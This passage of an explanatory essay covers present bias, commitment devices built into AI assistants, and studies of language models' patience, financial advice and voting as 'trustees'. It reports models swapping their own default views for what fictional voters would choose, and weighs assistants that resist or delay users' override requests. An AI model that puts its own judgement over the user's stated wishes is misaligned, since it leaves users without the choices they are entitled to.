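Finding the best design is hard for large tasks. Albers and Kraft (2016), in *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether removing some steps will get a present-biased person to the end for a given reward, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation, because the error it must allow for grows with the square root of the number of points in the graph. Deciding where to place rewards within a fixed budget is also NP-complete.

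These worst cases matter little for an evening's work. A task with ten arrows has only 1,024 possible sets of arrows to keep, and a computer can check them all. An assistant is more likely to fail because it doesn't know the user's β or how much effort each step will take.

### What trials of AI coaching have found

Researchers have tested AI tools that help people set goals and stick to them. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked 517 employed adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month. Some typed their goals without help, some first answered a written questionnaire, and some talked for about 22 minutes with an AI coach built on Claude. The 323 who returned two weeks later and passed the attention checks rated their progress from 1 to 7.

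| Support | Average progress |
|---|---|
| None | 3.02 |
| Questionnaire | 3.34 |
| AI coach | 3.45 |

The coach beat no support by 0.33 standard deviations, but its lead over the questionnaire was only 0.08, which could easily be chance. The coach made people feel 0.43 standard deviations more accountable than the questionnaire did, and in Schimpf and colleagues' statistical model, this accounts for a small gain in progress over the questionnaire. But the researchers didn't vary accountability by itself, and people who were more motivated from the start may have both felt more accountable and done more.

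Two features of the trial complicate the comparison. Of the 84 people who dropped out during the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, which had to spend at least 20 minutes on the task. Those who stayed in that group may have been unusually diligent, which would hide an advantage for the coach. Also, about 40 per cent of the goals set with the coach were unrelated to careers, compared with 11 per cent in the questionnaire group, so the groups were partly rating progress on different things. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

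An assistant may do harm if it writes the user's goals itself. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 American adults wrote a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection, and retyped them word for word. The AI's goals scored 4.69 out of 5 on criteria such as being specific and measurable, while the participants' own scored 3.70. Yet of the 332 people who returned two weeks later, 73 per cent of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two, compared with 47 per cent of those given AI goals.

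Chi and colleagues attribute much of this gap to a loss of ownership. People with AI goals agreed less that the goals felt like their own (4.2 against 6.2 out of 7). The loss was greatest among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for help. But people may have ignored the AI's goals partly for a simpler reason, that they were the wrong goals. The AI had only a short reflection to work from, and people agreed less that its goals reflected what they truly wanted (4.9 against 6.3). Participants also couldn't edit the AI's draft, which most users of an assistant would do.

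Either explanation is a reason for the assistant to ask the user to write Sunday's plan in their own words. If the assistant proposes "Finish the report by nine on Monday" and the user taps "OK", the user may feel little need to follow the plan. A plan the user only approved is also weaker evidence of what they want than one they wrote themselves.

Other tools act while the person is working. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant that asks what the user intends to do and then checks their screen every two seconds. When the user drifts off task, it politely suggests going back and repeats the suggestion every 30 seconds until they do. Twenty-two students and job seekers used the assistant for one week and, for another week, a simple reminder that displayed their intention and repeated it every 25 minutes. They were off task 10.4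 per cent of the time with the assistant and 16.6 per cent with the reminder.

The same AI system judged what counted as off task, so users may partly have learned to avoid what it flagged. Users also rated themselves as keeping to their intentions better with the assistant, but the difference was smaller (4.44 against 4.23 out of 5), and they found it more disruptive. The assistant doesn't assume work is the goal. If the user's stated intention is to rest, it treats opening a work document as the distraction, so it could also help someone who works too much keep a Friday evening free.

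Most of these trials were too short to show whether the effect lasts. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed people for 28 days. Each day before exercising, some participants watched a video with their own face on the body of someone fitter. By the last week, they had improved since the first day by about 30 percentage points more than a group without videos, in both wall-sits and crunches. But they improved faster than the other group only for about the first two weeks, and several said the videos had become repetitive. Only 15 of the 31 participants remained at the end. Since the other group watched no video at all, the study can't show whether seeing one's own face mattered.

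A one-week trial of motivational messages spoken in a clone of each participant's voice found no reliable benefit, and many people thought the recordings sounded funny.

### How easily should a user be able to override the rule?

Participants in all these trials could ignore the AI without penalty. A commitment device has to be harder to ignore, at least sometimes, so its designers must decide when the user can override it and how much effort that should take.

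HabitLab, an older tool that helps people spend less time online, lets users easily relax its rules. In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) studied logs from more than 8,000 of its users, who typically began with demanding interventions and moved to easier and easier ones. Yet many repeatedly chose to have the system ask them on their next visit instead of saving the easy setting.

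This looks like the behavior of the naive person who expects to post the package tomorrow. It could also be reasonable, since being asked again takes little effort and keeps the stricter setting available. But a user who picks the easy setting at every visit never gets the stricter one, whatever they expect to do next time.

Strict tools have the opposite problem, because people often get frustrated with software they can't override and abandon it, as Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) point out in *SwitchTube*. They built a phone app with two modes for watching YouTube. "Focus" opened with a search box and hid recommendations, while "Explore" opened with recommendations and played one video after another. Forty-six people who wanted to change how they used YouTube tried three versions of the app for a week each: one with only Focus, one with only Explore, and one that let them switch freely.

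Lukoff and colleagues found that people felt more in control and more satisfied with the version that let them switch freely, even though a tempted user could defeat the purpose by leaving Focus with one tap. That version also fitted their goals better. Some people, for example, liked to start with a search and explore from there.

HabitLab's users may have slipped where SwitchTube's didn't because the two kinds of change served different purposes. Someone who switches to Explore may want to relax and may have no plan to do anything else, whereas someone who makes a HabitLab intervention easier still has the same goal but is trying less hard to reach it. A week with each version may also have been too short for bad habits to form, and SwitchTube's recommendations weren't personalised, so they were probably less tempting than YouTube's.

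In the Monday report example, requiring a little effort to override the rule can separate good reasons from bad ones. A user with β = 0.7 gains 0.4 by cancelling on a normal evening and 6.4 when their child is ill. If overriding the rule takes 0.5 units of effort, perhaps to write a short explanation, they will override it only when the child is ill. The same effort won't stop a user with β = 0.5, who gains 2 by cancelling on a normal evening.

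A notice period could help both users. The assistant could agree to cancel Monday's report for any reason until Sunday night, but after that only for the exceptions on the user's list. Present bias doesn't favour cancelling on Sunday, but a user with a good reason, such as news that the client will read only the summary, can still cancel then. The same delay could apply to changes to the rule, so a tired user can't remove it at nine on Monday evening. For a user who tends to overwork, the assistant should instead delay requests to give up free time.

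The user should still be able to override the commitment immediately. They may have a medical or family reason that they don't want to type into a company's software, and the assistant may not believe a true reason. One option is to allow a fixed number of overrides with no questions asked. But a present-biased user might use them all on the first few tired evenings, like the person who used a cinema coupon on the mediocre film, and have none left when they have a fever.

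Unlike a locked box, an assistant can give way when the user keeps asking. If it refuses twice and gives way the third time, the user will soon learn that an override takes only two extra messages. The assistant should therefore change its answer only when it learns something new, however often the user repeats the same reason.

### A charter, a ledger and an escrow

Schrage's August 2026 working paper, *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, argues that an AI agent sides by default with whichever self is giving it instructions, even if nobody designed it to take sides. One of his examples is a finance chief who wants to go to bed and so clears 17 recommendations from an agent after midnight.

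Schrage proposes that users write a charter in advance, setting out what the agent may do, what it should question and when it must ask permission. The charter tells the agent not to assume that the latest instruction outranks earlier commitments. Suppose a finance chief has told the agent to flag any supplier's renewal that raises the price by more than 5 per cent, then at eleven at night tells it to approve one. The agent records the conflict in a ledger and points it out to the user, without complying or refusing.

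For important decisions, the agent would also ask which assumption, standard for success, constraint or trade-off has changed since the rule was made. The user may well have a good answer, and the charter lets them reverse earlier decisions. The ledger would record how those reversals turned out, so the user could learn which kinds of second thoughts tend to be right.

The example leaves out who settles the conflict, and when. If the finance chief can settle it at eleven that night, the tired self still decides, after one extra step. If the renewal has to wait until morning, the charter delays the decision, which could be expensive if the contract lapses at midnight. Anyone writing a charter would need to specify what happens in the meantime.

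Schrage's other device, "Reflective Escrow", holds back finished work until the user submits a revised request that shows a change in their thinking. It would apply only to decisions with serious consequences. But a user whose first request was right would have to invent a change, and a user in a hurry could ask another AI to write the revision.

Schrage reports no test of the charter, the ledger or the escrow. The goal-setting trial suggests that people should write their own charters, and the HabitLab logs suggest that many would gradually weaken them. Schrage also concedes that people may not want an agent to keep score of their different selves, and that agents that "simply do things" may win the market.

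### Why a provider might prefer to give way

The companies that sell assistants may have little reason to offer strict ones. Schrage thinks the market mainly rewards agents that spare users effort, and expects people who use agents to avoid thinking to report being happier and more productive. If so, a company that judges its assistant by satisfaction ratings would not notice a problem. Like firms that profit when customers mispredict their own behavior, it could earn more by granting users' requests in the moment than by holding them to their earlier plans.

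Some evidence points the other way. People who talked to the AI coach were more willing to recommend it than those who filled in the questionnaire, although the difference had faded two weeks later. In the attention study, 14 of the 22 participants said they would use the assistant again, compared with 11 for the simple reminder, even though they found the assistant more disruptive. But these people had volunteered for a study, and neither tool refused them anything.

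If a strict assistant won't write to the colleague, the user can also paste the request into another assistant or write the message themselves. If this takes 0.3 units of effort, the strict assistant can't make cancelling any harder than that. A penalty of 0.3 is enough for users with a β above about 0.71, but the user with β = 0.7 needs more than 0.4. When switching is this easy, the assistant can help people with a mild bias but not those with a stronger one.

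Users who want a stronger commitment need to place part of it outside the assistant. They could set the calendar to delay any deletion, whichever program requests it, or put money at stake with a separate company. A promise to the colleague would also help, since switching to another assistant won't change what the colleague expects.

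## Patience when choosing for someone else

A commitment device leaves the decision with the user but makes one option harder to choose. The user could instead let someone else decide. On Monday evening, a friend could decide whether the user should write the report, without having to do the work themselves. If the friend gives the user's effort (6) and benefit (8) equal weight, the report is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so the friend tells the user to write it.

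The beta-delta model doesn't guarantee that people choose more patiently for others than for themselves, because β describes how people treat their own present. Economists and psychologists have tested whether they do, and the results conflict.

### Money for strangers and relatives

In *What Is for Me Is Not for You*, Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011) scanned the brains of people choosing between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one, either for themselves or for someone else. According to a follow-up paper, *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* (Albrecht, Volz and colleagues, 2013), the sooner payment was between €5 and €40, and the later one was 1 to 50 per cent larger and came two or four weeks afterwards. Some sooner payments were available that day, and others were at least two weeks away.

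Areas of the brain associated with reward were more active when one payment was immediate, but only when people chose for themselves and not when they chose for the other person. People also chose more patiently for the other person. Overall, they took the sooner payment in 51 per cent of choices when it was immediate and 41 per cent when it was delayed, but these figures combine choices for oneself and for the other person.

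In *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are on the Family Tree*, Ziegler and Tunney (2012) varied how close the other person was. Seventy students answered 450 hypothetical questions about whether someone should accept a sum now or wait between a week and five years for $1,000. That person was the student themselves, a parent or sibling, an aunt, uncle, nephew or niece, a cousin, a best friend or a stranger.

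Ziegler and Tunney used a hyperbolic model to estimate how steeply students discounted delayed payments when choosing for themselves and for others. Students discounted most steeply for themselves and less steeply for people less closely related to them. But they were about as impatient for best friends as for close relatives, so closeness seems to matter more than shared genes. Every question included an immediate payment, however, so we can't tell whether students had less present bias for strangers or just discounted the future less steeply overall.

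### When delegates choose less patiently

In *(Im)patience by proxy*, de Oliveira and Jacobson (2021) used work instead of money because friends who choose payments for each other can settle up afterwards. They recruited 220 people in pairs of friends and asked them to divide a tedious transcription task between that day and a session six weeks later. Each person chose for themselves and for either their friend or a stranger, and that friend or stranger also chose for them. The exchange rate varied, so each minute put off added between half a minute and four minutes of later work.

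People who knew nothing about the other person's patience gave them, on average, 2.1 fewer minutes of work that day than they gave themselves. The gap was 1.4 minutes for friends, which was only marginally significant, and 2.8 for strangers. At some of the middle exchange rates, people put off three or four more minutes of work for strangers than for themselves. If each minute put off becomes two minutes later, putting off three adds six minutes to the second session.

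De Oliveira and Jacobson think people meant well but wrongly expected others to be less patient than themselves. Among participants who weren't told how patient their friend claimed to be, 34 per cent thought their friend was less patient than they were, and 22 per cent thought the friend was more patient. When other participants were given this information, the gap for friends almost disappeared. The gap for strangers stayed at about 2.5 minutes, though it was no longer statistically significant.

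That explanation is plausible but not well established. The gap for friends could have narrowed by chance, and it made little difference whether the friend claimed to be patient or impatient.

De Oliveira and Jacobson also didn't design their experiment to measure β. They report that Kölle and Wenner (2019) found less present bias when people allocated work for someone else than for themselves, but no reliable difference in δ. The review *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* describes the result more strongly, reporting time inconsistency in people's choices for themselves but not for others.

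The two findings are compatible, because a delegate can be free of present bias and still misjudge the other person's patience. Suppose a delegate has no present bias but thinks the user's δ is 0.7 when it is 1. The delegate values the report at −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 and cancels it, just as a user with β = 0.7 would.

Other results also conflict. *Other People's Money* reports that people were less patient with an anonymous participant's money when that person was also choosing for them. De Oliveira and Jacobson's participants also chose for each other, so reciprocity may explain some of the disagreement. In *The Self–Other Decision Effect in Intertemporal Choice*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied outcomes measured in time instead of money and found that people chose the smaller, sooner option more often for others. De Oliveira and Jacobson also cite a 2019 study by Rong and colleagues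 that found no difference in patience between choosing money for oneself and for a stranger. The rule that people are patient when choosing for others is therefore too simple to build into an assistant.

### Why a delegate might be more patient

Several explanations could account for greater patience, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The delegate doesn't feel the temptation | Extra patience only when one option is immediate |
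| Distance makes people think about others more abstractly | More patience for more distant people, even when both options are delayed |
| The delegate fears blame | Choices that change when the other person will learn who decided |
| People think patience is the proper answer | More patience when the question is what someone "should" do |
| The delegate pays less attention | Choices closer to a coin toss, which can look like more or less patience |

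Kölle and Wenner's result fits the first explanation best, because choices for others differed in β but not reliably in δ. The brain scans fit it too, though they don't show that weaker activity caused the patient choices. Ziegler and Tunney's results fit both the temptation and distance explanations, since people may share a best friend's excitement about $500 today more than a stranger's. *Better together* combines the two, suggesting that people empathise less with strangers and so gain some distance from their own emotional impulses. Distance alone does not explain why de Oliveira and Jacobson's participants postponed more work for strangers than for themselves.

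Fear of blame could make a delegate less patient or more patient. A friend may complain tonight about having to work, or next month about having been allowed to put the work off. Testing this explanation would require varying whether the other person finds out who made the choice, which none of these experiments did.

The wording of the question may also matter. In *Standing in Your Peer's Shoes Hurts Your Feats*, people expected their peers to give more impatient advice than they would choose to follow themselves. The paper points out that asking what someone *should* choose invites a more restrained answer, because people generally regard self-control as a virtue. Ziegler and Tunney asked what other people should do, but they also used "should" when students chose for themselves. Wording could still explain the difference if students read "Should you accept $500 now?" as asking what they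 wanted.

Carelessness can make an impatient person look more patient when they choose for someone else. *Behavioral Economic Phenomena in Decision-Making for Others* reports more uninterpretable preferences when people chose for others, and suggests that they were paying less attention. Suppose someone picks the later payment 30 per cent of the time for themselves. When choosing for a stranger, they decide at random a quarter of the time and otherwise choose as they would for themselves. They will then pick the later payment 35 per cent of the time for the stranger (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 50), without having thought about what the stranger would prefer. The same carelessness will lower the rate to 65 per cent for someone who picks the later payment 70 per cent of the time for themselves.

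But inattention can't be the whole explanation. De Oliveira and Jacobson's participants assigned others more work for that day when putting it off had worse consequences, so they were taking those consequences into account.

### Removing other people's impatient options

In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied "choice architects", participants who put together menus of payments at different dates for someone else to choose from. The architects often removed impatient options, believing that this would help the other person, even though they could give advice instead.

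They did this even when all the payments were in the future, which present bias can't justify. Someone who prefers €20 in four weeks to €25 in six must have a reason other than present bias, such as rent due in four weeks or a low δ. The long-run criterion therefore gives an architect no grounds for removing the €20 option.

An earlier version of the paper, *Projective Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2019), sets out three possible motives. Architects might act like well-informed planners who remove an option only when it would harm the chooser. They might project their own mistakes and remove options they wish they could resist themselves. Or they might project their own ideals and try to make other people choose as they themselves aspire to. The third motive explained the results best.

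The difference is clearest in an architect who easily waits for larger payments and so has no mistake of their own to project. If they still remove the early payment because they think sensible people wait, they are projecting an ideal.

Ambuehl and colleagues also found that people's choices in the laboratory predicted their support for real paternalistic policies. Designers of AI assistants may behave similarly. A designer who leaves the "cancel" button off Monday's reminder makes that choice for every user. If the designer admires people who finish their reports, they may sincerely believe that omitting it helps everybody.

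### Correction, imposition or indifference

Suppose a delegate insists on the Monday report because it seems to be worth 2. Whether this helps depends on the user.

| User's situation | What the delegate overlooks | Result of writing the report |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 and δ = 1 | Nothing | +2 |
| β = 1 and δ = 0.7 | Tuesday's benefit matters less to this user | −0.4 |
| A child is ill, so the effort is 12 | The user's need that evening | −4 |

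The delegate corrects a mistake for the present-biased user, at least as that user judges it on Sunday, but it imposes more patience on the user with a low δ than that user ever had. The parent loses the most, because the delegate treats this Monday like any other.

Asking on Sunday would distinguish present bias from steady impatience, but it wouldn't reveal an indifferent delegate. Researchers could test for indifference by changing the user's circumstances and seeing whether the delegate's decision changes. A delegate who gives the same answer whether or not the child is ill isn't showing good judgement, even if the answer seems patient.

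Even an attentive delegate may miss something, because the feelings that tempt a person also carry information about what they need. Ziegler and Tunney acknowledge this in discussing medical decisions. Choices made by unrelated people may look best economically, but that ignores how the person living with the outcome feels about it. A doctor and a close relative may therefore disagree about what the same patient would want. Ziegler and Tunney say that whether the economic benefit should outweigh personal satisfaction is a value judgement.

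### Instructing an AI delegate

None of these experiments involved an AI delegate. An assistant doesn't get Monday evening off if it cancels the report, so the reward can't tempt it as it tempts the user. But that doesn't make its decisions patient or accurate. Its patience depends on how developers trained it, and researchers have to measure that patience separately.

De Oliveira and Jacobson's results suggest an assistant should be careful about assuming its user procrastinates. Asking "Are you a patient person?" at sign-up probably won't help much, because participants' answers to a similar question didn't reliably predict how they divided their own work. It would be better to ask on Sunday how the user wants to divide the work on this particular report.

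The experiments apply most directly when someone uses an assistant to decide for another person. Suppose a daughter manages her father's money and tells the assistant to refuse small luxuries so that his savings last. She may be following a plan he made, or projecting her own ideals about thrift. The assistant should ask what her father wants and not treat her patience as evidence of his.

These experiments are less informative about users who give instructions about their own lives, because the experiments changed who received the outcome. A user who tells an assistant to cancel the report still gets the evening off. The 2013 follow-up by Albrecht and colleagues is closer to this situation, because its 30 participants watched someone else choose payments for them. Several reward-related areas of their brains were still more active when an immediate payment for themselves was possible. People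 evidently still responded to an immediate reward when someone else made the choice, but the study measured brain activity and couldn't show what they would have told the other person to choose.

People may well give an assistant more patient instructions than they would follow themselves, because they often give those instructions in advance. Researchers would have to vary both the timing and who carries out the decision to find out whether instructing someone else has an effect of its own. Suppose a user's β is 0.7 when they act alone and rises to 0.8 when they put the decision into words for an assistant. The table shows what the report would then be worth to them.

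| When the user decides | Acting alone | Instructing an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Monday | −0.4 | 0.4 |

On Sunday the user chooses to write the report either way, so only Monday's decision would show whether instructing the assistant has an effect. If it has none, both Monday values are −0.4. A study that compared Sunday instructions with Monday actions would mix the effect of timing with the effect of delegation.

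Jamison and Wegener, in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, propose that people treat their future selves as separate persons, and cite evidence that imagining one's own future uses brain systems similar to those for thinking about other people's minds. Albrecht and colleagues found signs of weaker emotional engagement both when people chose between two future payments for themselves and when they chose for someone else. If Jamison and Wegener are right, a user who plans Monday's work on Sunday is already choosing for someone else, so giving the plan to an assistant may add little patience.

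The assistant should record when the user gave each instruction and when its effects begin. If a user types "From now on, cancel my Monday reports" at nine on Monday evening, the instruction gets them out of that night's report, so it may be less of a considered policy than it sounds. The assistant could ask on Tuesday whether the user wants the rule to apply to later Mondays.

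## The time preferences of language models and the advice they give

Researchers have tried to measure how language models weigh the present against the future. Some have asked models to choose between an earlier and a later payment. Others have studied the advice that models give to people who describe their finances, or have told models to vote in a person's long-term interest. These measures may not agree, since a model that picks the later payment in a test might still advise a user to spend.

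### What models choose in tests

A common test of human patience is a 27-item questionnaire developed by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues. Each item offers a smaller sum today or a larger one after a delay of between a week and about six months. Under the hyperbolic formula V = A/(1 + kD), each item has a value of k at which the two options are worth the same. For $55 today or $75 in 61 days, that value is about 0.006 per day. People who discount more steeply than that take the $55 and the rest wait, so the full set of answers narrows down a person's k.

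In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that language models had a discount rate (k) below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days, which is more than 200 days for the models and about 77 for people. But the models' patience was unstable. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

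The researchers also asked 30 models to choose between an investment that would pay $20,000 in six months and one that would pay at least $100,000 in ten years. When a question set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, still chose the ten-year investment about half the time, largely because of where that option appeared in the question. Only leading commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the $20,000 at least 95 per cent of the time. A choice that looks patient may therefore come from a model that has ignored the deadline.

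Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen3-4B's time preference by altering its internal activity. They found a pattern in that activity that separated short-term answers from long-term ones, and strengthened it while the model was running. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer rose about 3.4-fold. Strengthening the pattern further made the writing worse. They tested this on only one small model, and they call the evidence suggestive.

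In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) try to measure models' patience separately from their competence. Their test asks models to choose between money now and more money later, and produces three scores: how patient the choices are, how consistent they are, and how well the model does a similar task with a single clear goal. If a model can't work out which payment is worth more at a given interest rate, its choices aren't a meaningful measure of patience. Most recent models scored well on consistency and competence, and 36 variations of the prompt made little difference to the patience score.

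In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) directly told 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". Each model then read a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the first choice where it would wait. The researchers converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so a model that fully followed both instructions would show a gap of 0.33 between the two conditions.

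Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close. Both reason before they answer, which may have helped them with the awkward format. Some models, including GPT-4o, even tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A test based on the marshmallow experiment shows how much a fictional character can affect a model's patience. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) ran 19,200 simulated participants on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each minute, participants could eat the marshmallow for 1 point or keep waiting, and those who lasted about 20 minutes got 2 points. About 76 per cent waited to the end, and half of those who gave in did so at the very start.

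The odds of giving in during any one minute were 66 times as high for participants with a child's persona as for those with an adult's. Participants told they craved sweets also gave in far more often than those told they felt neutral about them. When the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings, almost everyone waited. Forcing participants to question themselves before each decision raised the odds of giving in by 42 per cent.

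### What a test without consumption can measure

In the marshmallow test, the marshmallow and the wait existed only in the prompt. The same model played both the impatient child and the patient adult. The results therefore show how the model continues a story about a child who craves sweets, but not whether the model itself finds anything tempting.

Questionnaires about money have a similar problem. Even for people, the date of a payment is a poor guide to when they will enjoy spending it. A language model has nothing to spend money on, so it gives up nothing by choosing the later sum. It may be giving the textbook answer. Going from $55 to $75 in 61 days is a return of 36 per cent, and most financial advisers would tell anyone who could afford to wait to take the $75.

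The questionnaire also misses the kind of impatience that leads people to cancel the Monday report. A one-day delay reduces the report's benefit from 8 to 7.90 with k = 0.013, and to 7.96 with k = 0.005. Both values are well above the 6 units of effort, so both the average person in the comparison and the models would write the report. Every item includes a payment today, so the questionnaire can't separate present bias from steady impatience.

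Researchers can still use these tests to identify models that ignore deadlines or can't follow an instruction to be patient. But to find out how a model might affect its users, they have to study the advice it gives users.

### Financial advice for an unusually patient person

About half of adults in Britain and the United States say they use AI tools for financial guidance, according to industry surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked American adults to describe their finances and write prompts for advice on spending and investing. They kept the prompts of 952 people and simulated what would happen to someone who followed the resulting advice every year for life.

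The simulation follows 1,000 imaginary people from age 22, through retirement at 65, until age 90 at the latest. Each year it assigns each person a prompt written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to fit that person. GPT-5.2 replies in up to 200 words, and a second model turns the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then draws pay rises, job losses and investment returns at random.

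Choukhmane and colleagues then worked out how patient a perfectly consistent person would have to be to build up that much wealth by choice, and expressed this as an annual discount factor. They write the factor as β, but it corresponds to δ in the beta-delta model, where β measures present bias. The last column of the table compounds the factor over 30 years, ignoring the chance of dying before then.

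| Model | Prompts | Annual discount factor | Weight on enjoyment 30 years away (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Written by respondents | 1.034 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written by respondents | 1.054 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Written by respondents | 1.032 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Structured, written by researchers | 0.990 | 0.74 |

A discount factor of 1 gives next year's enjoyment the same weight as this year's. Economists usually assume that people have a factor slightly below 1. At 1.034, next year's enjoyment counts 3.4 per cent more than this year's, so a 25-year-old would give a pleasure at 55 about 2.7 times the weight of the same pleasure today.

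The user who cancels Friday evenings with friends, whose β is above 1, plans to enjoy themselves and then backs out. Someone with a δ above 1, such as 1.034, instead plans to put enjoyment off and sticks to the plan, so reminding them of what they planned would not help.

Choukhmane and colleagues suggest two reasons for such cautious advice. It might allow for money that people want to leave to their children, though respondents rarely mentioned this, or it might allow for users who save less than they are told to. If people save only three-quarters of any target, an adviser who wants them to save 15 per cent of their income should recommend 20 per cent. But a user who follows that advice exactly will save a third more than the adviser thinks best.

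That allowance would be a mistake if a developer let the assistant move users' money itself. The assistant would transfer the full 20 per cent every month, so the advice that suited forgetful savers could leave them with too little to spend.

The advice may also come from rules of thumb. Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 per cent, and over 98 per cent of retirement withdrawals were at or below 4 per cent of savings, a limit many financial advisers use. After a job loss, simulated income and recommended spending both fell by about half, although most people had savings to draw on. A patient planner would have built up those savings partly for such an emergency. The estimated discount factor therefore summarises how much GPT-5.2's advice makes people save, whether or not the advice came from weighing their future against their present.

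The results with the structured prompt support this reading. That prompt included the person's full finances and the returns and taxes to expect, and it instructed GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. The estimated factor fell to 0.990, and the advice relied less on round numbers and recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss. The respondents' own prompts were short, averaging 43 words about their finances and 27 for each request. The factor of 1.034 therefore describes the advice people get when they write prompts the way they usually do.

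### One user's savings

One respondent, aged 25, asked how to go out more and enjoy life, and said they "actually struggle to justify spending". The simulation assigned this prompt to an imaginary 26-year-old with take-home pay of $62,223. GPT-5.2 replied that they could safely spend more, and suggested saving 15 to 25 per cent of their pay and putting $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. The second model converted this advice into $17,845 of saving, or 29 per cent of take-home pay.

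That total includes $5,400 put into bonds, which is exactly 12 times $450, the middle of the range for the fun account. The second model may therefore have counted money for going out as savings. Mistakes like this could make the advice look more patient than it was. They probably don't explain the overall result, because Choukhmane and colleagues found very similar spending over people's lives when they skipped the second model and asked for figures directly.

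Many respondents could use more savings. In every age group, over a fifth had less than $10,000, whereas almost everyone in the simulation passed that amount by age 30. People following the advice would also hold more in diversified share funds, as standard theory recommends. The advice could help a user who keeps meaning to save, but one who already saves too much could postpone more pleasures and later regret it.

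The amount also depends on who writes the prompt. Prompts from people who had not used AI for financial advice led to about $100,000 less wealth at age 60, almost entirely because the advice was to save less. Prompts from women led to about $60,000 less than prompts from men, mainly because the advice put less of their money into shares, so this gap reflects caution about risk more than a difference in patience. The advice also varied when the researchers sent the same prompt five times, typically by about $3,200 a year in recommended spending.

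All these figures describe people who follow the advice exactly, every year, for decades. The study doesn't measure how real people respond to it. They might ignore it, save half as much, or keep asking until they get an answer they like. Present bias could also interfere, since someone who sincerely agrees to save 20 per cent may still spend the money on payday. Choukhmane and colleagues leave the effect on behaviour to future research, though they cite early evidence that users of one AI investment adviser act on its recommendations.

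### Voting in someone's long-term interest

An assistant could also be told to judge what is best for a user in the long run. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with political votes. In political theory, a delegate votes as the people they represent would, while a trustee votes for what they think is in those people's interests. The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, in versions that newer models have since replaced.

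They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional American voters. In the delegate condition, each model predicted how a voter would vote on a policy. In the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for that voter in the short term and the long term. The researchers then combined the two scores:

overall score = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

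One voter, Maria, is a Republican who lives with her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. The trustee therefore votes no if α, the weight on the short term, is above 0.5 and yes if it is below. At α = 0.2, for example, yes scores 67 and no scores 55.

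Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in the prompt, and called this view the model's default. The table shows how often the votes matched the default on issues where experts disagree, such as immigration and the minimum wage.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, with most weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
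| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Republican voters accounted for much of the change. Votes cast on their behalf matched the models' defaults 19 per cent of the time under a delegate and 62 per cent under a trustee, while the figure for Democrats fell from 92 to 86 per cent. Votes cast on behalf of people earning under $50,000 also changed much more than those for people earning over $100,000.

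On questions where experts largely agree, the trustee usually moved votes towards the expert view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. But the models' defaults almost always matched the expert view on these questions, so this improvement could have the same cause as the shift on contested issues.

A vote that moves towards the default isn't necessarily wrong. Maria might well be better off with universal healthcare, even though she would vote against it. The voters were fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had understood their interests.

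The case of another voter, Margaret, suggests that looking further ahead is only part of the explanation. She is a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance, and GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65. Acting as her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and a no vote at 50 and 40, so yes wins whatever the value of α. Her vote changed because the model switched from predicting what she would choose to scoring what would benefit her. Its explanation of those benefits focused mostly on money and security, and gave little weight to the belief in self-reliance that had decided her predicted vote.

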